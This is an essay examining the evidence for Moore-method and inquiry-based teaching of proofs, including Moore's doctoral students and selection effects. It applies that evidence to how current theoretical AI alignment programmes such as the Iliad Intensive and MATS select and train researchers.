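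This result may differ from Bastani and colleagues' because the tasks were different. Fischer and colleagues' students were trying to understand a text, and explanations of confusing paragraphs directly help with that. Bastani and colleagues' students were supposed to be practising solving problems, but the AI solved them instead. If this is right, a programme could let people use AI freely to understand a definition or a published proof, but restrict it while they are trying to construct a proof themselves. When they get stuck, the AI should give the smallest hint that lets them continue, as a Moore-method teacher would. This is a reasonable guess, but none of these trials tested the arrangement on proofs.

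AI might at least make hints easier to provide, which could matter a great deal to a small programme with few mentors. *StudentBench* (2026), a randomised comparison of tutors for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school, found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. This result may not extend to a participant's own half-finished proof, because GRE questions have standard solutions and a good hint on such a proof has to start from what the participant has tried.

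AI can also question a student's reasoning, as a classmate does by asking "why does that follow?" *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of calculus students, 92 in total. One group solved problems without explaining them, another picked explanations from a menu, and the third wrote its own explanations and got feedback from AI. All three groups learned, and writing explanations with AI feedback improved the quality of students' explanations on new kinds of problem. In the third group, students still did the thinking and the AI criticised it, a use of AI that students in the Maryland trial almost never chose.

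### Do the results apply to people with mathematics degrees?

The experiments provide evidence about cause and effect, but their participants were quite unlike the applicants to a programme in theoretical alignment. Hodds and colleagues studied the most similar group. Their training worked about equally well for first-, second- and third-year students, which suggests that it does not help only beginners. But with roughly 25 students in each year, they could easily have missed a moderate decline in the benefit. People who have already read hundreds of proofs may explain each line to themselves without being told to, and would then gain little from the training.

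The findings about worked examples should carry over when someone moves into an unfamiliar field, because limits on working memory affect everyone. A mathematics graduate who wants to understand the work on AI debate, for example, would probably waste weeks if asked to invent fractional block sensitivity themselves. Because the field is new to them, they could instead start by working through the example in which Alice says that two thirds of the papers support a claim. They know enough mathematics to then make a sensible attempt at the case of 50 papers out of 99 on their own, before anyone explains the general definition.

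It is much less clear whether these results apply to research independence. Almost all the experiments tested whether people had learned specific material, usually within days or weeks. Supporters of the Moore method could accept every result above and reply that they aim to teach something else, such as the habit of continuing without help, which may take years to develop. A teacher who explains each solution after an hour might raise test scores but do less to build that habit. General skills were learned slightly better when instruction came first, which counts a little against this reply, but those skills were far simpler than research.

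Productive failure also relies on a teacher who knows the answer. Students can safely fail to prove that there are infinitely many triadic primes, because the teacher will then show them M and explain what their attempt lacked. Nobody can yet do that for a participant who has spent a month failing to define what it means for an AI system to want something. A mentor can point out that the latest definition also applies to a stone, but can't say how close it is to the right one.

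## Moore's doctoral students, graduate courses and research independence

Short experiments can't measure the habit of working without help if it takes years to develop, but students' later careers might show it. Supporters of the Moore method therefore often point to what Moore's students achieved. *Reform and Tradition in Mathematics Education*, an essay on Moore and his teacher G. B. Halsted, calls Moore's success unparalleled in American history, based on how many of his students became prominent.

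### What Moore's students went on to do

Moore learned to do research in much the way he later taught it. When he was a student at Texas, Halsted asked him whether one of David Hilbert's axioms for geometry followed from the others, without mentioning that E. H. Moore of Chicago (no relation) had already published the answer. E. H. Moore acknowledged the student's proof as an improvement on his own, according to *The Beginnings of the R. L. Moore School of Topology* (Lewis, 2004). R. L. Moore took his doctorate at Chicago in 1905. Zitarelli's *The Genesis of the Moore Method* traces the main ingredients of the method to his nine years at the University of Pennsylvania. Moore returned to Texas in 1920 and taught there until 1969.

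*The R.L. Moore Papers*, from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), counts 50 people who earned doctorates under Moore. Three of them joined the National Academy of Sciences, three led the American Mathematical Society (AMS) and five led the MAA. The University of Texas quotes Parker's biography as saying that these students have 1,678 doctoral descendants, counting their own doctoral students, those students' students and so on. People who adopt the method still cite such figures, as a teacher at Birmingham in England does in an article for Advance HE.

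This success was concentrated in a small group. Six people held the eight presidencies, because Raymond Wilder and R. H. Bing each led both societies. All six were among Moore's first 20 doctoral students and finished between 1923 and 1948. UT Austin publishes a list of all 50 students, compiled by Ben Fitzpatrick, who had studied with Moore. By Fitzpatrick's figures, 28 of the 50 supervised doctorates, 285 in total, and six of those 28 supervised slightly more than half.

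The number of Moore's academic descendants is weak evidence about his teaching, because it includes everyone whose line of advisers leads back to him, however those advisers taught. Mary Ellen Rudin, one of his most successful students, preferred to lecture, and her doctoral students are included too. Asked why she didn't use the Moore method, she said, "I guess I don't believe in it" (Albers and Reid, in *An Interview With Mary Ellen Rudin*).

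Presidencies have a different weakness as evidence. Rudin recalled that Moore gave his students a strong sense of duty to take part in both societies, so they may have held office more often than equally good mathematicians with other advisers.

### How Moore chose his students

Lewis thinks the method depended on Moore having a lot of control over who took his classes, and that few American universities in the 1920s would have suited him so well. Moore kept students who already knew some topology out of his graduate class because they would have spoiled it for the others. According to Devlin's Angle (2015), a column by the mathematician Keith Devlin, students also had to promise not to buy a textbook.

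Moore regularly taught calculus to undergraduates, partly to find people for his topology course. Rudin met him on her first day at the university in 1941, at the mathematics table in the gymnasium where students registered. They talked for a long time, and she later concluded that he had been checking whether she used words such as "if", "then", "and" and "or" as a mathematician would. The next day she found that he was her trigonometry teacher, and she took a course from him every semester until she left Texas with a doctorate.

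Moore waited for stronger evidence from Wilder, who had come from Brown University to study actuarial mathematics. Moore didn't at first want a "Yankee" in the class, and only really accepted him after he proved the arcwise connectedness theorem, by all accounts the great hurdle of the course. The theorem states that any two points of a connected open region can be joined by an unbroken path that stays inside the region and never crosses itself.

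In the ordinary plane the proof is short. A point is *reachable* if a chain of straight segments inside M connects it to the starting point A. Every point of M is the centre of a small disc inside M, and a straight segment joins the centre to any other point of the disc, so the points of the disc are either all reachable or all unreachable. Any unreachable points would therefore split M into two separate open pieces, which is impossible because M is connected. Cutting any loops out of the chain gives the path.

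Moore's students had a much harder task because they started from axioms about "points" and "regions", without straight lines or distances, and had to build the path from chains of smaller and smaller regions. Anyone who could do this without having read a similar proof was already a promising researcher.

Moore's classes also drove some students out. Rudin's graduate class at first had a sixth student, whom she called very smart but not strong enough to compete with the others. Moore always called on him first, then had another student show him the correct solution. Rudin said "we killed off" this student right away, and she disliked that side of Moore's teaching even though she had taken part in it. Students who gave up this way don't count against Moore in a list of completed doctorates.

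Moore, a committed segregationist, also kept Black students out of his classes after the University of Texas began admitting them in 1950. Vivienne Malone-Mayes, who earned a doctorate in mathematics there in 1966, said that one professor would not let her enrol because he refused to teach Black people and thought educating women was a waste of tax money. Baylor Magazine's *A Remarkable Legacy* recounts this without naming the professor, who was Moore. *Dear University of Texas Students*, by the mathematician Richard Tapia (2019), calls Moore a great teacher and "perhaps the most racist mathematician of all time". The university took Moore's name off its mathematics building in 2020.

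Moore had good reason to know that he was excluding people who could do the work. His first doctoral student, J. R. Kline, supervised two Black mathematicians, Dudley Woodard and William Claytor, at Pennsylvania. In 1933 Kline wrote to Moore that Claytor's thesis was "perhaps the best that I have ever had done under my direction". Moore later included both Woodard and Claytor in a list he compiled of mathematicians who had cited his work.

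Moore's exclusion of Black students was a serious injustice, and it also makes his record harder to interpret. Few universities then would employ a Black mathematician, so a professor who taught only white students would have had more students with distinguished careers even if the teaching made no difference.

### How selection alone could produce such a record

An example with invented numbers shows how much selection can affect a professor's record of producing successful students. Suppose a professor teaches 1,000 beginners over many years, and 50 of them are exceptional. An exceptional student who takes a doctorate has a 30% chance of a distinguished career, and anyone else has a 2% chance. The teaching doesn't change either probability.

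The professor watches the beginners try to prove things and invites 50 to stay for a doctorate. The professor is a good judge, so 40 of the 50 are exceptional. The expected number of distinguished careers is

40 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.02 = 12.2.

If a colleague picked 50 of the same 1,000 beginners at random, an average of 2.5 would be exceptional, and the expected number would be

2.5 × 0.30 + 47.5 × 0.02 = 1.7.

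The professor appears to be seven times as good a teacher as the colleague, but is only a better judge of talent.

Now suppose the professor's teaching raises every student's chance of a distinguished career by a quarter. The expected number of such careers among 50 students rises from 12.2 to about 15.3, but luck would typically move the actual number by about three in either direction. So even someone who knew exactly how talented the students were at the start could not reliably tell a useful method from a useless one by counting distinguished careers.

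The record would therefore look impressive whether or not Moore's teaching had an effect. His teaching may still have had one, because his undergraduate classes could have trained students while testing them.

### Comparing Moore with other advisers

One of the usual measures of an adviser's success is how many of his students became president of the American Mathematical Society. Moore's contemporary George Birkhoff, who didn't use the Moore method, had at least as many as Moore did. The society's list of past presidents includes Marston Morse, Marshall Stone and Charles Morrey, who all took their doctorates under Birkhoff at Harvard.

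Birkhoff's Harvard could attract many of the strongest students in the country, while Texas had no nationally famous senior mathematicians when Moore arrived. Moore's student Bing had been a high-school teacher and football coach. Matching Birkhoff from Texas suggests that Moore either taught unusually well or was unusually good at spotting talent others had missed.

Halmos credited Moore with a record number of doctoral students, but Fitzpatrick says L. E. Dickson and H. S. Wall each supervised more. Wall taught at Texas from 1946, but his students are not an ideal comparison group, because he and Moore shared information about students and Moore strongly influenced many of Wall's.

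Moore's students can also be compared with one another, because some had much more of his teaching than others. Of the first 27, 17 had a bachelor's degree before they took a course from him. Of the last 23, all but four had taken lower-level courses from Moore or his colleagues. The first 27 went on to supervise an average of 8.5 doctorates each, compared with 2.4 for the last 23, and nobody in the later group became president of either society. If longer exposure to this kind of teaching produced better researchers, one might expect the later group to have done better.

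This decline may have other causes. Moore was over 70 when the later students finished, topology had moved towards methods he didn't teach, and academic jobs became scarce around 1970. The figures don't show that more exposure to Moore's teaching harmed students, but they don't support the idea that it brought more benefit either. Rudin, who had the most exposure among the early stars, is one case in favour of that idea.

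Fitzpatrick also points to five successive students, from Gail Young to Rudin, of whom four became presidents of the MAA and four became vice-presidents of the AMS, and wonders whether any other adviser could match this. But choosing the best five in a row after seeing how everyone's career went would make almost any adviser look better. Four of the five were in graduate school together, and Rudin described her classmates as a team that competed fiercely but stayed close throughout their careers. They may have learned as much from one another as from Moore.

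A better comparison would follow everyone who enrolled in Moore's first graduate course, including those who dropped out, alongside people with similar records who began similar courses elsewhere. Fitzpatrick provides some of the names, listing 15 mathematicians who studied with Moore but wrote their theses under someone else, and ten more who left Austin in the 1960s to study elsewhere. But most of these people stayed in mathematics, and nobody seems to have traced the rest of the students or made the full comparison.

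### Confidence, and the cost of not reading

Accounts from Moore's students give a better idea of how his training might have worked. Rudin believed she would never have become a mathematician without Moore. He had built up her confidence until she felt she could solve any problem once someone gave her the definitions, and having "failed 5,000 times" had not changed that. George Hallett, who left mathematics to work on electoral reform, credited Moore for his own ability to find inconsistencies in draft laws. John Green, who became a biostatistician in industry, said Moore's classes were largely responsible for his success.

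Rudin's account also shows that Moore gave advanced students more practice at research than the usual description of his method suggests. His lists mixed true statements with false ones, and easy exercises with unsolved problems. Students worked on whatever they liked. They couldn't tell which kind of problem they had chosen, so they had to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and when to give up. For her thesis, Rudin found a counterexample to a well-known conjecture from one of these lists. A teacher of theoretical alignment could easily make such a list, although students would still be working from definitions someone else had written.

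At that point Rudin had never seen a mathematics paper. She didn't know the standard definition of "compact", and she wrote in Moore's private vocabulary, in which an open set was a "region". The mathematicians Pixley and Roy later worked through the thesis and published a much simpler description of her technique, which is now named after them.

Rudin said she "felt cheated" because she had a doctorate but knew no algebra, no analysis and none of the topology that other graduate students knew. She thought that the faster Moore's students learned after leaving him, the better they did. Fitzpatrick reports that several others with successful academic careers also had mixed feelings about their training and wished it had been broader, particularly in algebraic methods. Most of those who supervised doctorates made sure their own students learned some algebra.

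Outsiders noticed the narrowness too. The Princeton topologist Solomon Lefschetz joked that a topology book covering only the Moore school's subject would be like a zoology book covering only the rhinoceros. Halmos admired Moore's teaching but thought that only the greatest of his students, such as Wilder and Bing, had overcome "the handicap of being a Moore student" (MacTutor).

Moore's approach had some clear drawbacks. Anna Mullikin, his third doctoral student, proved an important result in her thesis, but the Polish mathematician Zygmunt Janiszewski had published it years earlier. Rediscovering a good theorem is strong evidence of ability, but it adds nothing to mathematical knowledge. Four of Moore's students in a row, between 1955 and 1957, wrote theses about spirals in the plane, a subject that interested few people outside his school. The article based on Bing's thesis also seems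 to have attracted little interest, since he still had 48 of the original 50 reprints when he offered to send one to anyone.

The spirals also suggest a limit to the independence Moore taught. Students chose freely from the statements he gave them, but he had decided what kinds to include. Someone who doesn't read the literature has little way of knowing whether a question matters to anyone else.

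Still, the most successful students overcame the gaps in their training. Wilder helped combine Moore's topology with the algebraic topology studied at Princeton, Bing moved on to three-dimensional spaces, and Rudin used set theory to transform her field. They could apparently learn what they needed after they left. The gaps may have mattered more for less able students.

Rudin said that some of Moore's students and their successors had used his method very effectively by combining it with teaching students to read other people's work. But she also noticed that her own doctoral students, who knew far more than she had at their stage, were not always as confident. Moore thought that reading other people's work destroyed confidence. If he was right, a course has to balance reading against confidence, and the best balance may depend on the topic. Someone working on AI debate needs to know a lot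 of complexity theory, while someone trying to define "wanting" has fewer useful results to read and may need more confidence to begin.

### A proof course for new graduate students

The mathematics educators Annie and John Selden developed a modern graduate course at New Mexico State University and have studied it in much more detail than anyone recorded Moore's. They designed it in response to a widespread belief among mathematics faculty that many new graduate students have trouble constructing proofs. They call their approach inquiry-based and "very modified" Moore method in *A Beginning Graduate Transition-to-Proof Course* (2007).

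Selden, McKee and Selden (2010), in *Affect, behavioural schemas and the proving process*, describe the first four times they taught the course. Each time, four to six advanced undergraduates and beginning graduate students met twice a week for 30 meetings of 75 minutes. The course notes contained definitions, theorems and requests for examples, but no proofs. There were no formal lectures; the students presented their own proofs, and the class discussed the reasoning and the writing. The teachers cared less about covering particular topics than about giving students experience with as many types of proof as possible.

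The three researchers filmed every class and watched the recording the next day to plan the following meeting. One of them also tutored students individually. Few programmes could give so few students this much attention. The Educational Advancement Foundation supported the course and also paid for the Colorado evaluation.

The researchers' main idea was to divide a proof into two parts. The *formal-rhetorical* part follows from the logic of the statement and the definitions, so a student can write it without real insight. The *problem-centred* part requires an idea. One example is the theorem that if applying g and then f gives a one-to-one function, then g is also one-to-one. (A function is one-to-one if different inputs always give different outputs.) The theorem's conclusion is about g, so the formal-rhetorical part begins "Suppose g(x) = g(y)" and ends "so x = y". The problem-centred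 part is the idea of applying f to both sides, which gives f(g(x)) = f(g(y)). Since the combined function is one-to-one, x = y.

In an earlier study that Selden and colleagues cite, 15 of 16 undergraduates got this wrong in a final examination because they started from the assumption about the combined function instead of from what they had to prove about g. A student called Willy did something similar on the 26th day of the Seldens' course. He wrote down the hypotheses of a theorem about topological spaces, started listing what they meant, and got no further, even after two hints to look at the last line of the proof. He had a complete proof by the next class.

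Selden and colleagues attribute such mistakes to habit. With practice, a student who recognises a familiar situation takes the next step automatically, which leaves more attention for the hard part of the proof. Bad habits are also automatic, and knowing the correct rule may not be enough to stop them. One student, Edward, had seen at least 11 examples of how to handle the phrase "for all" in a proof, but still wrote "for any ε" after fixing a particular ε.

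Another student, Mary, said she had acquired the right habit in an earlier analysis course. At first she did what her teacher told her because she wanted full marks, and it made her uncomfortable. By the end of the semester, after many repetitions, it made sense to her. Her experience doesn't fit well with Moore's maxim about telling students as little as possible, since her teacher told her exactly what to do before she understood it.

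The case most relevant to research is Sofia, a first-year graduate student. When she didn't know what to do next, she tended to make a guess that had little to do with the problem, and then got stuck. Early in the course, the class had to prove that if a set A is contained in a set B, then A ∩ C is contained in B ∩ C for any set C. Sofia started with an element that was not in A, when the proof should start with an element of both A and C.

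During seven tutoring sessions, Sofia's tutor tried to give her better things to do when she was stuck. She could draw a figure, look for consequences of the hypotheses, review her work, or leave the problem for a while. In one session she couldn't see how to show that an object belonged to a set with a complicated definition. The tutor asked whether 6 belongs to the set of numbers of the form 2n, and why. Sofia answered that it does because 6 = 2 × 3, then used the same reasoning on the original problem. She needed less help with the rest of the proof.

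By the end of the course, Sofia could complete at least a few proofs that required an idea. She proved one theorem in the final examination and another, with a small omission, in a take-home examination. This is encouraging, because she had learned to do something useful when she didn't know how to continue. But Selden and colleagues had no comparison group, and although students took a test at the start, the article doesn't report how scores changed. Sofia may have improved because of the individual tutoring, or because a semester of graduate mathematics gave her more practice. Her teachers also chose which students to describe and were judging their own course.

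### How researchers could measure independence

A teacher can measure one part of independence by recording how much help a student needs. Selden and Selden's *Teaching Proving by Coordinating Aspects of Proofs with Students' Abilities* describes two students who were trying to prove that a set with n elements has 2ⁿ subsets. They had worked out how to get from two elements to three, but were puzzled when they reached four. The teacher asked what going from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 made them think of, and they immediately said "induction". Selden and Selden suggest later giving such students a theorem for which they have to think of induction themselves. Doing so would show a small but observable gain in independence.

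It is much harder to measure whether someone can choose and formulate a question. In the Colorado survey, students rated how often they found their own ways of thinking, and the ratings of IBL students as a whole hardly changed. But a student could give a high rating without ever having chosen a problem.

A doctoral thesis seems like better evidence of independence, but how much independence it requires depends on the adviser. The mathematician George Pólya told Albers and Reid that he never gave a student a thesis problem unless he knew it could be done, and when pressed, he admitted this meant he had done it himself. Rudin usually offered two or three problems that she had thought about enough to believe they were not too difficult, though some of her students didn't need this help. Moore gave out unsolved problems without saying they were unsolved. Students of these three advisers could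 therefore write equally good theses with very different degrees of independence.

Undergraduate research programmes have the same difficulty. A student typically spends a summer on an open problem under a mentor who has chosen it and judged that a beginner can make progress on it. Evaluations often ask participants how much they gained, or count how many go on to graduate school. The ratings may mostly reflect whether students enjoyed the summer, and many participants were probably heading for graduate school anyway. Publications are more objective, but a joint paper doesn't show who had the idea. The same is true of joint papers from mentored alignment fellowships. No randomised study in mathematics seems to have tested whether supervised research makes people better at choosing and formulating questions.

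Evidence from graduate courses is just as thin. The Seldens' course took four to six students at a time and had taught at most 24 when Selden and colleagues described it, and they reported on only a few. Moore's 50 doctoral students are more numerous and had much longer careers, but they have no comparison group.

What people do after leaving their adviser is probably the best evidence of their independence, because the adviser is no longer choosing their problems. One test is whether they do good work in a field the adviser didn't know, as several of Moore's students did. James Cornette moved into mathematical biology, and Michael Proffitt turned to atmospheric research, where his measurements helped explain the hole in the ozone layer. Another test is whether people outside the adviser's circle use their work. Moore seems to have valued this test, because he left out his own doctoral students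 when he compiled his list of citations.

Theses alone do not show these differences. Harlan Miller completed a doctorate under Moore eight years before Rudin did. Miller became an influential teacher and administrator, but according to Rudin, she did no mathematical research after her thesis.

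## How theoretical alignment programmes select and train people

Current programmes that train people for theoretical alignment last between three and fourteen weeks, whereas Moore could teach a student for years before the student wrote a thesis. The programmes therefore depend heavily on what participants can already do when they arrive. Some teach existing theory, and others start participants immediately on open problems with a mentor.

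### A month of taught theory

Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, ran its first Intensive in London in April 2026 and scheduled five more for the same year, in London and Berkeley. *What is the Iliad Intensive?* describes a four-week course that runs from 10am to 6pm, five days a week, with about 6.5 hours of learning a day, or 130 hours in total. Iliad compressed the August course into three weeks. Each day has its own topic. The organisers mix lectures, reading, discussion, coding and mathematics exercises, which participants do alone or in pairs. In the spring they were still experimenting with the mix, and they thought students liked exercises, coding and variety.

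*The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) contains the April curriculum, in which some days come close to a Moore-method problem sheet. On the reinforcement learning day, participants who choose the theory option prove a series of standard results, including that two well-known learning algorithms converge. Another module uses exercises to build up the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that ignores limits on computing power. The exercises lead to three main theorems, one of which is that AIXI learns to do well in environments where learning is possible.

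Other days move much faster. The agent foundations module covers coherence arguments, Löb's theorem, safe self-modification, reasoning under logical uncertainty, two decision theories and the thermodynamics of optimisation. A Moore-method class could spend weeks on any of these.

A fast course may leave some claims unexamined, such as one in a passage on coherence arguments. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can lead it through a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off. The course materials conclude that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a utility function, meaning that it scores every option and prefers those with higher scores. A reader objected to this conclusion in a comment.

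The conclusion could fail for an agent that prefers $110 to $100 but has no preference between a certain painting and either sum. No utility function fits these preferences, because the painting would need the same score as both sums. The agent could lose $10 by swapping $110 for the painting and then the painting for $100, but it can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. It is still debatable whether such an agent behaves "as if" it had a utility function, and the reader acknowledged that the point had been controversial. A teacher using Moore's approach could give a class the claim without saying whether it is true, as Moore did with the lists he gave Rudin.

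The published exercises come with solutions, so participants can check a proof without convincing anyone else. Organisers could still withhold the solutions until everyone has made a serious attempt, which would bring the course closer to productive failure.

Iliad (2026) reports that the April participants generally liked the course and recommend it to others, but that the teaching was not consistently as good as the organisers wanted and not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics. Neither the praise nor the criticism measures how much mathematics the participants learned.

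### Mentored research and a university course

The Intensive and the Iliad Fellowship both grew out of a pilot run with PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt). *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025) describes a six-week programme in which people with a doctorate, postdoctoral experience or the equivalent worked with established mentors on a research proposal. The aim, according to PIBBSS (2025), was for participants to win philanthropic funding and continue their research afterwards. Winning a grant shows that a proposal persuaded a funder, which is useful but rather indirect evidence that the research is good.

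The two successors announced in Iliad (2026) separate teaching from research. The Intensive is for teaching, and the Fellowship gives people about three months to work on a project with a mentor. Doing well in the Intensive can lead to a place in the Fellowship. The Fellowship is aimed at people who have, or could be doing, a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but it doesn't require the degree. The autumn cohort ran from 7 September to 4 December 2026, and fellows could drop in on Intensive lectures.

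According to the call for applications that Opportunity Desk (2026) reposted, fellows should finish with a fleshed-out research proposal. This goal makes sense even in a three-month programme, because writing a proposal gives a fellow practice at choosing and formulating a question. As with a joint paper, though, a reader can't tell how much of the proposal came from the mentor.

Iliad has added three more Fellowship cohorts, each lasting 11 or 14 weeks and starting between October and December, because "timelines are short" and it wants people in the field sooner (Iliad, 2026). If powerful AI may arrive within a few years, a training method that takes a decade to work is not much use to alignment, even if it eventually produces better researchers.

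MATS is much larger, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each cohort, and covers mostly empirical and policy research, with some theory. Its autumn fellowship ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December (MATS, 2026). Fellows work on research with a mentor from the start. Vanessa Kosoy's stream offered a one-hour group call each week, replies to messages within a day or two, and detailed comments on drafts. Applicants had to solve mathematical problems and were expected to know how to search the literature and fill gaps in their own knowledge, which Moore's students had to learn after they left him.

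Dovetail (2026), a research group in agent foundations, advertised a smaller programme, closer in size to the Seldens' graduate course. It was a ten-week fellowship in graduate-level mathematics for people living in the UK, with two researchers leading a group of about four.

The most conventional option is *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course at the Fields Institute in Toronto, which Yevgeny Liokumovich teaches from 14 September to 9 December 2026. It has three hours of lectures a week and an office hour on Fridays. The course has no formal prerequisites and is open to up to 60 students. The lectures run for ten weeks and cover topics from scaling laws to decision theory, and students present projects in the last two weeks. The whole grade depends on the project, which should aim to contribute something new.

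Students get about 30 hours of lectures, less than a quarter of the learning time in an Intensive, and then have to find an open question and make progress on it. That is a big leap, though a strong student might manage it, especially with help in office hours. But the course has no advertised problem sheets, so a student who can't yet construct proofs would have to practise elsewhere.

### Earlier attempts to teach by exercise

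People in alignment were trying to learn theory through exercises well before the Intensive. In November 2018 Scott Garrabrant posted a series of exercises, some of them with Sam Eisenstat, on fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a function must leave some input unchanged. Garrabrant thought learning enough mathematics to understand all such theorems was good preparation for agent foundations. *Fixed Points* collects the posts, which contain about 30 exercises and examples of how agent foundations uses the results.

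Readers could work alone or start a local group. They could also post solutions, partial solutions or confusions online, but had to hide them so that nobody would see them by accident. This kept much of what is useful in the Moore method without requiring a teacher, but readers had no obligation to keep going. In LessWrong's *Fixed Point Theorems*, the set on topology has 51 comments, while the set on iteration, posted five days later, has 12. Comments are a poor measure of how many people solved the problems, but one would expect a drop like this if many people gave up after the first set.

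In 2025, Gergely and Kōshin, from the alignment organisation ALTER and the Monastic Academy, offered a six-week online course in learning theory, the mathematics behind Kosoy's agenda. Gergely had a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had been working with Kosoy for two years. Each week, they planned an hour of lectures, an hour of discussion and a problem set that would take about two hours. To encourage commitment, they charged participants $200 in advance, then refunded $25 for each week attended and the last $50 for finishing.

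The course began with a set of hard questions that Gergely had written for a workshop in 2024. The organisers worked backwards to the material someone would need to answer them, decided that teaching it would take a long course, and ran six weeks as a trial. They built the course around problem sets because they had seen problem sets get people to the point of using the mathematics. The design is sensible, but the only evidence offered for it is the organisers' impression, and they don't seem to have published results from the trial.

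John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, recommends a very different kind of preparation in a study guide for people who want to do similar work. He favours breadth over depth and covers subjects from convex optimisation to biology and economics. He advises readers to keep 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try each new tool on them. Moore would presumably have objected to so much reading, but it would fill the kind of gaps that Rudin regretted.

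### Practising how to formulate a conjecture

Wentworth also tried to train people to turn vague ideas into mathematics, the skill that theorem sequences mostly leave out. *MATS Models*, written while Wentworth was mentoring at MATS in summer 2022, describes workshops for practising this skill and uses planning a party as an example.

One person begins with a story about wanting ten people, who could all be doing different things that night, to end up in the same room. The person then makes a specific claim, that the ten invitations must agree on the time and place. They generalise this to say that a system's actions have to "point in the same direction" to steer part of the world into a small set of outcomes. After that, they name each thing in the claim, decide what kind of mathematical object it is, and try to write a formal statement.

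Finally, they check whether the mathematics allows the same changes as the story. For example, the party could be on Saturday instead of Friday, provided that all the invitations change together. A formal statement that rules out Saturday is too narrow, and one that allows half the invitations to give each day leaves out the requirement that they agree.

A partner helps throughout, mainly by asking for concrete examples and repeating the idea back. The partner must not suggest solutions or add ideas, because a half-formed intuition is easy to replace with someone else's. This resembles Moore's refusal to help but allows a lot of conversation. According to Wentworth, practically everyone is too polite in this role and should interrupt more.

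These workshops come closer to what agent foundations needs than anything in a standard Moore-method course, but there is little evidence about whether they work. Participants said they got a lot out of doing each one once, but Wentworth didn't know how often people should repeat them, or whether they taught the skills "in a lasting way at all".

### How much of this is inquiry-based learning?

None of these programmes uses the Moore method, although most have some of its features.

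| | Planned sequence of theorems | Students present | Peers criticise | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Moore method | Yes | In every class | Yes | Yes |
| Iliad Intensive | On some days | Not a listed activity | In pairs and discussions | No, the published exercises include them |
| Iliad Fellowship and the earlier residency | No | No fixed format | Advice comes from mentors | Open problems have none |
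| Kosoy's MATS stream | No | No fixed format | Possible in the weekly call | Open problems have none |
| Fields course | No | Projects, in the last two weeks | Possible after presentations | Projects have none |
| Online learning theory course | Weekly problem sets | No fixed format | Possible in weekly discussion | For the entry questions |
| Fixed-point exercises | Yes | By posting online | In comments | Hidden until the reader chooses to look |
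| Wentworth's workshops | No | To a partner | Constantly | New conjectures have none |

These programmes differ most from Moore's classes in how often people defend a proof in front of others. A student in the Fields course presents a project near the end, when there is little time to act on criticism, whereas Moore's students could try again at the next meeting. The Intensive is about the right size for participants to present proofs to each other, but this would take time away from its 20 topics.

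Fellows in a mentored project aren't given the solution because nobody has one, so if a fellow makes no progress in ten weeks, the mentor may not know whether the cause is the fellow, the approach or the problem.

### How strongly the programmes select

For its autumn programmes, Iliad (2026) said it would choose applicants "on the basis of estimated mathematical strength". Its earlier description of the Intensive also mentioned research experience, general competence and motivation. The first Intensive wasn't very hard to get into, with 16 participants from 40 applicants. An organiser told someone who had taken undergraduate courses in calculus and probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that they would probably have got into the April cohort. The organisers warned that later rounds could be more competitive.

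MATS is much more selective. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, streams reviewed about 600 of them, and about 120 received offers. For the empirical track, MATS scored applicants on research skills (50%), technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). Mathematics made up a fifth of technical execution, or 7% of the total. A good theorist with little experience of machine learning could easily score badly on this formula, though MATS has a separate theory track.

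MATS has also checked how well its selection works, which few programmes of any kind do. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (MATS, 2026) tests whether the combined score predicted which applicants a stream would want. In pairs of one applicant whom a stream ranked and one whom no stream ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is partly circular, because a low score usually stopped an applicant from reaching the streams at all. Among applicants who did reach the streams, it was 68%.

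It is harder to predict who will do good research once they arrive. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compares applications from three earlier cohorts with mentors' later ratings. Application features accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. (The accompanying text gives less than 25%, which doesn't match two of the three figures.) These percentages are probably too high, because with 55 fellows, nine features made of completely random numbers would account for about 17% of the variation on average.

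However, this analysis included only people MATS had already admitted. If MATS admits only people with strong applications, the differences between them will be small and won't predict much. The same information might predict performance much better among all 2,200 applicants, most of whom never get a mentor's rating.

Reviewers' ratings of applicants' research independence, a quality relevant to the Moore method, seemed to have some predictive value in the two cohorts that had them. A coding test did worse. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that the test measured something evaluators valued in applicants but that didn't lead to better research engineering during the fellowship.

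Even a mediocre selection process can make a programme look very effective. Suppose application scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later research performance, accounting for 25% of its variation, and both follow a bell curve. A programme that takes the top 120 of 2,200 applicants would admit people who later perform, on average, about 1.0 standard deviation better than the applicant pool. Taking the top 16 of 40 would give an advantage of about 0.5 standard deviations. Both programmes could get these results without teaching anything. For comparison, the effects of teaching in the better experiments on guidance were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations.

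### Should the field select people or train them?

Wentworth made the best-known argument for training in a 2021 essay, *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*. Suppose a project needs someone in the top eighth of the population in each of five unrelated skills. Only one person in 8⁵, or 32,768, will qualify. If the project needs ten such skills, the figure is about one in a billion. The number of people to search through therefore grows exponentially with the number of skills, while the time needed to train someone grows roughly linearly.

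Skills tend to be correlated, so more people will qualify than this suggests. Wentworth agrees but thinks the correlations are too weak to change the conclusion. A more serious problem is the assumption that people can learn all the skills. If only one person in eight can learn to formulate a good definition, however well we teach them, a programme still has to search for those who can, and training reduces the search only for the other skills.

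Wentworth admits that most institutions don't know how to train people well, and suggests this is because selecting people is usually cheaper. Improving a training method requires a test of whether it is working, but an institution with such a test can instead give it to lots of people and take those who pass. This works for most jobs, where plenty of people already have the skills, but not when hardly anyone does, which Wentworth thinks is the situation in alignment.

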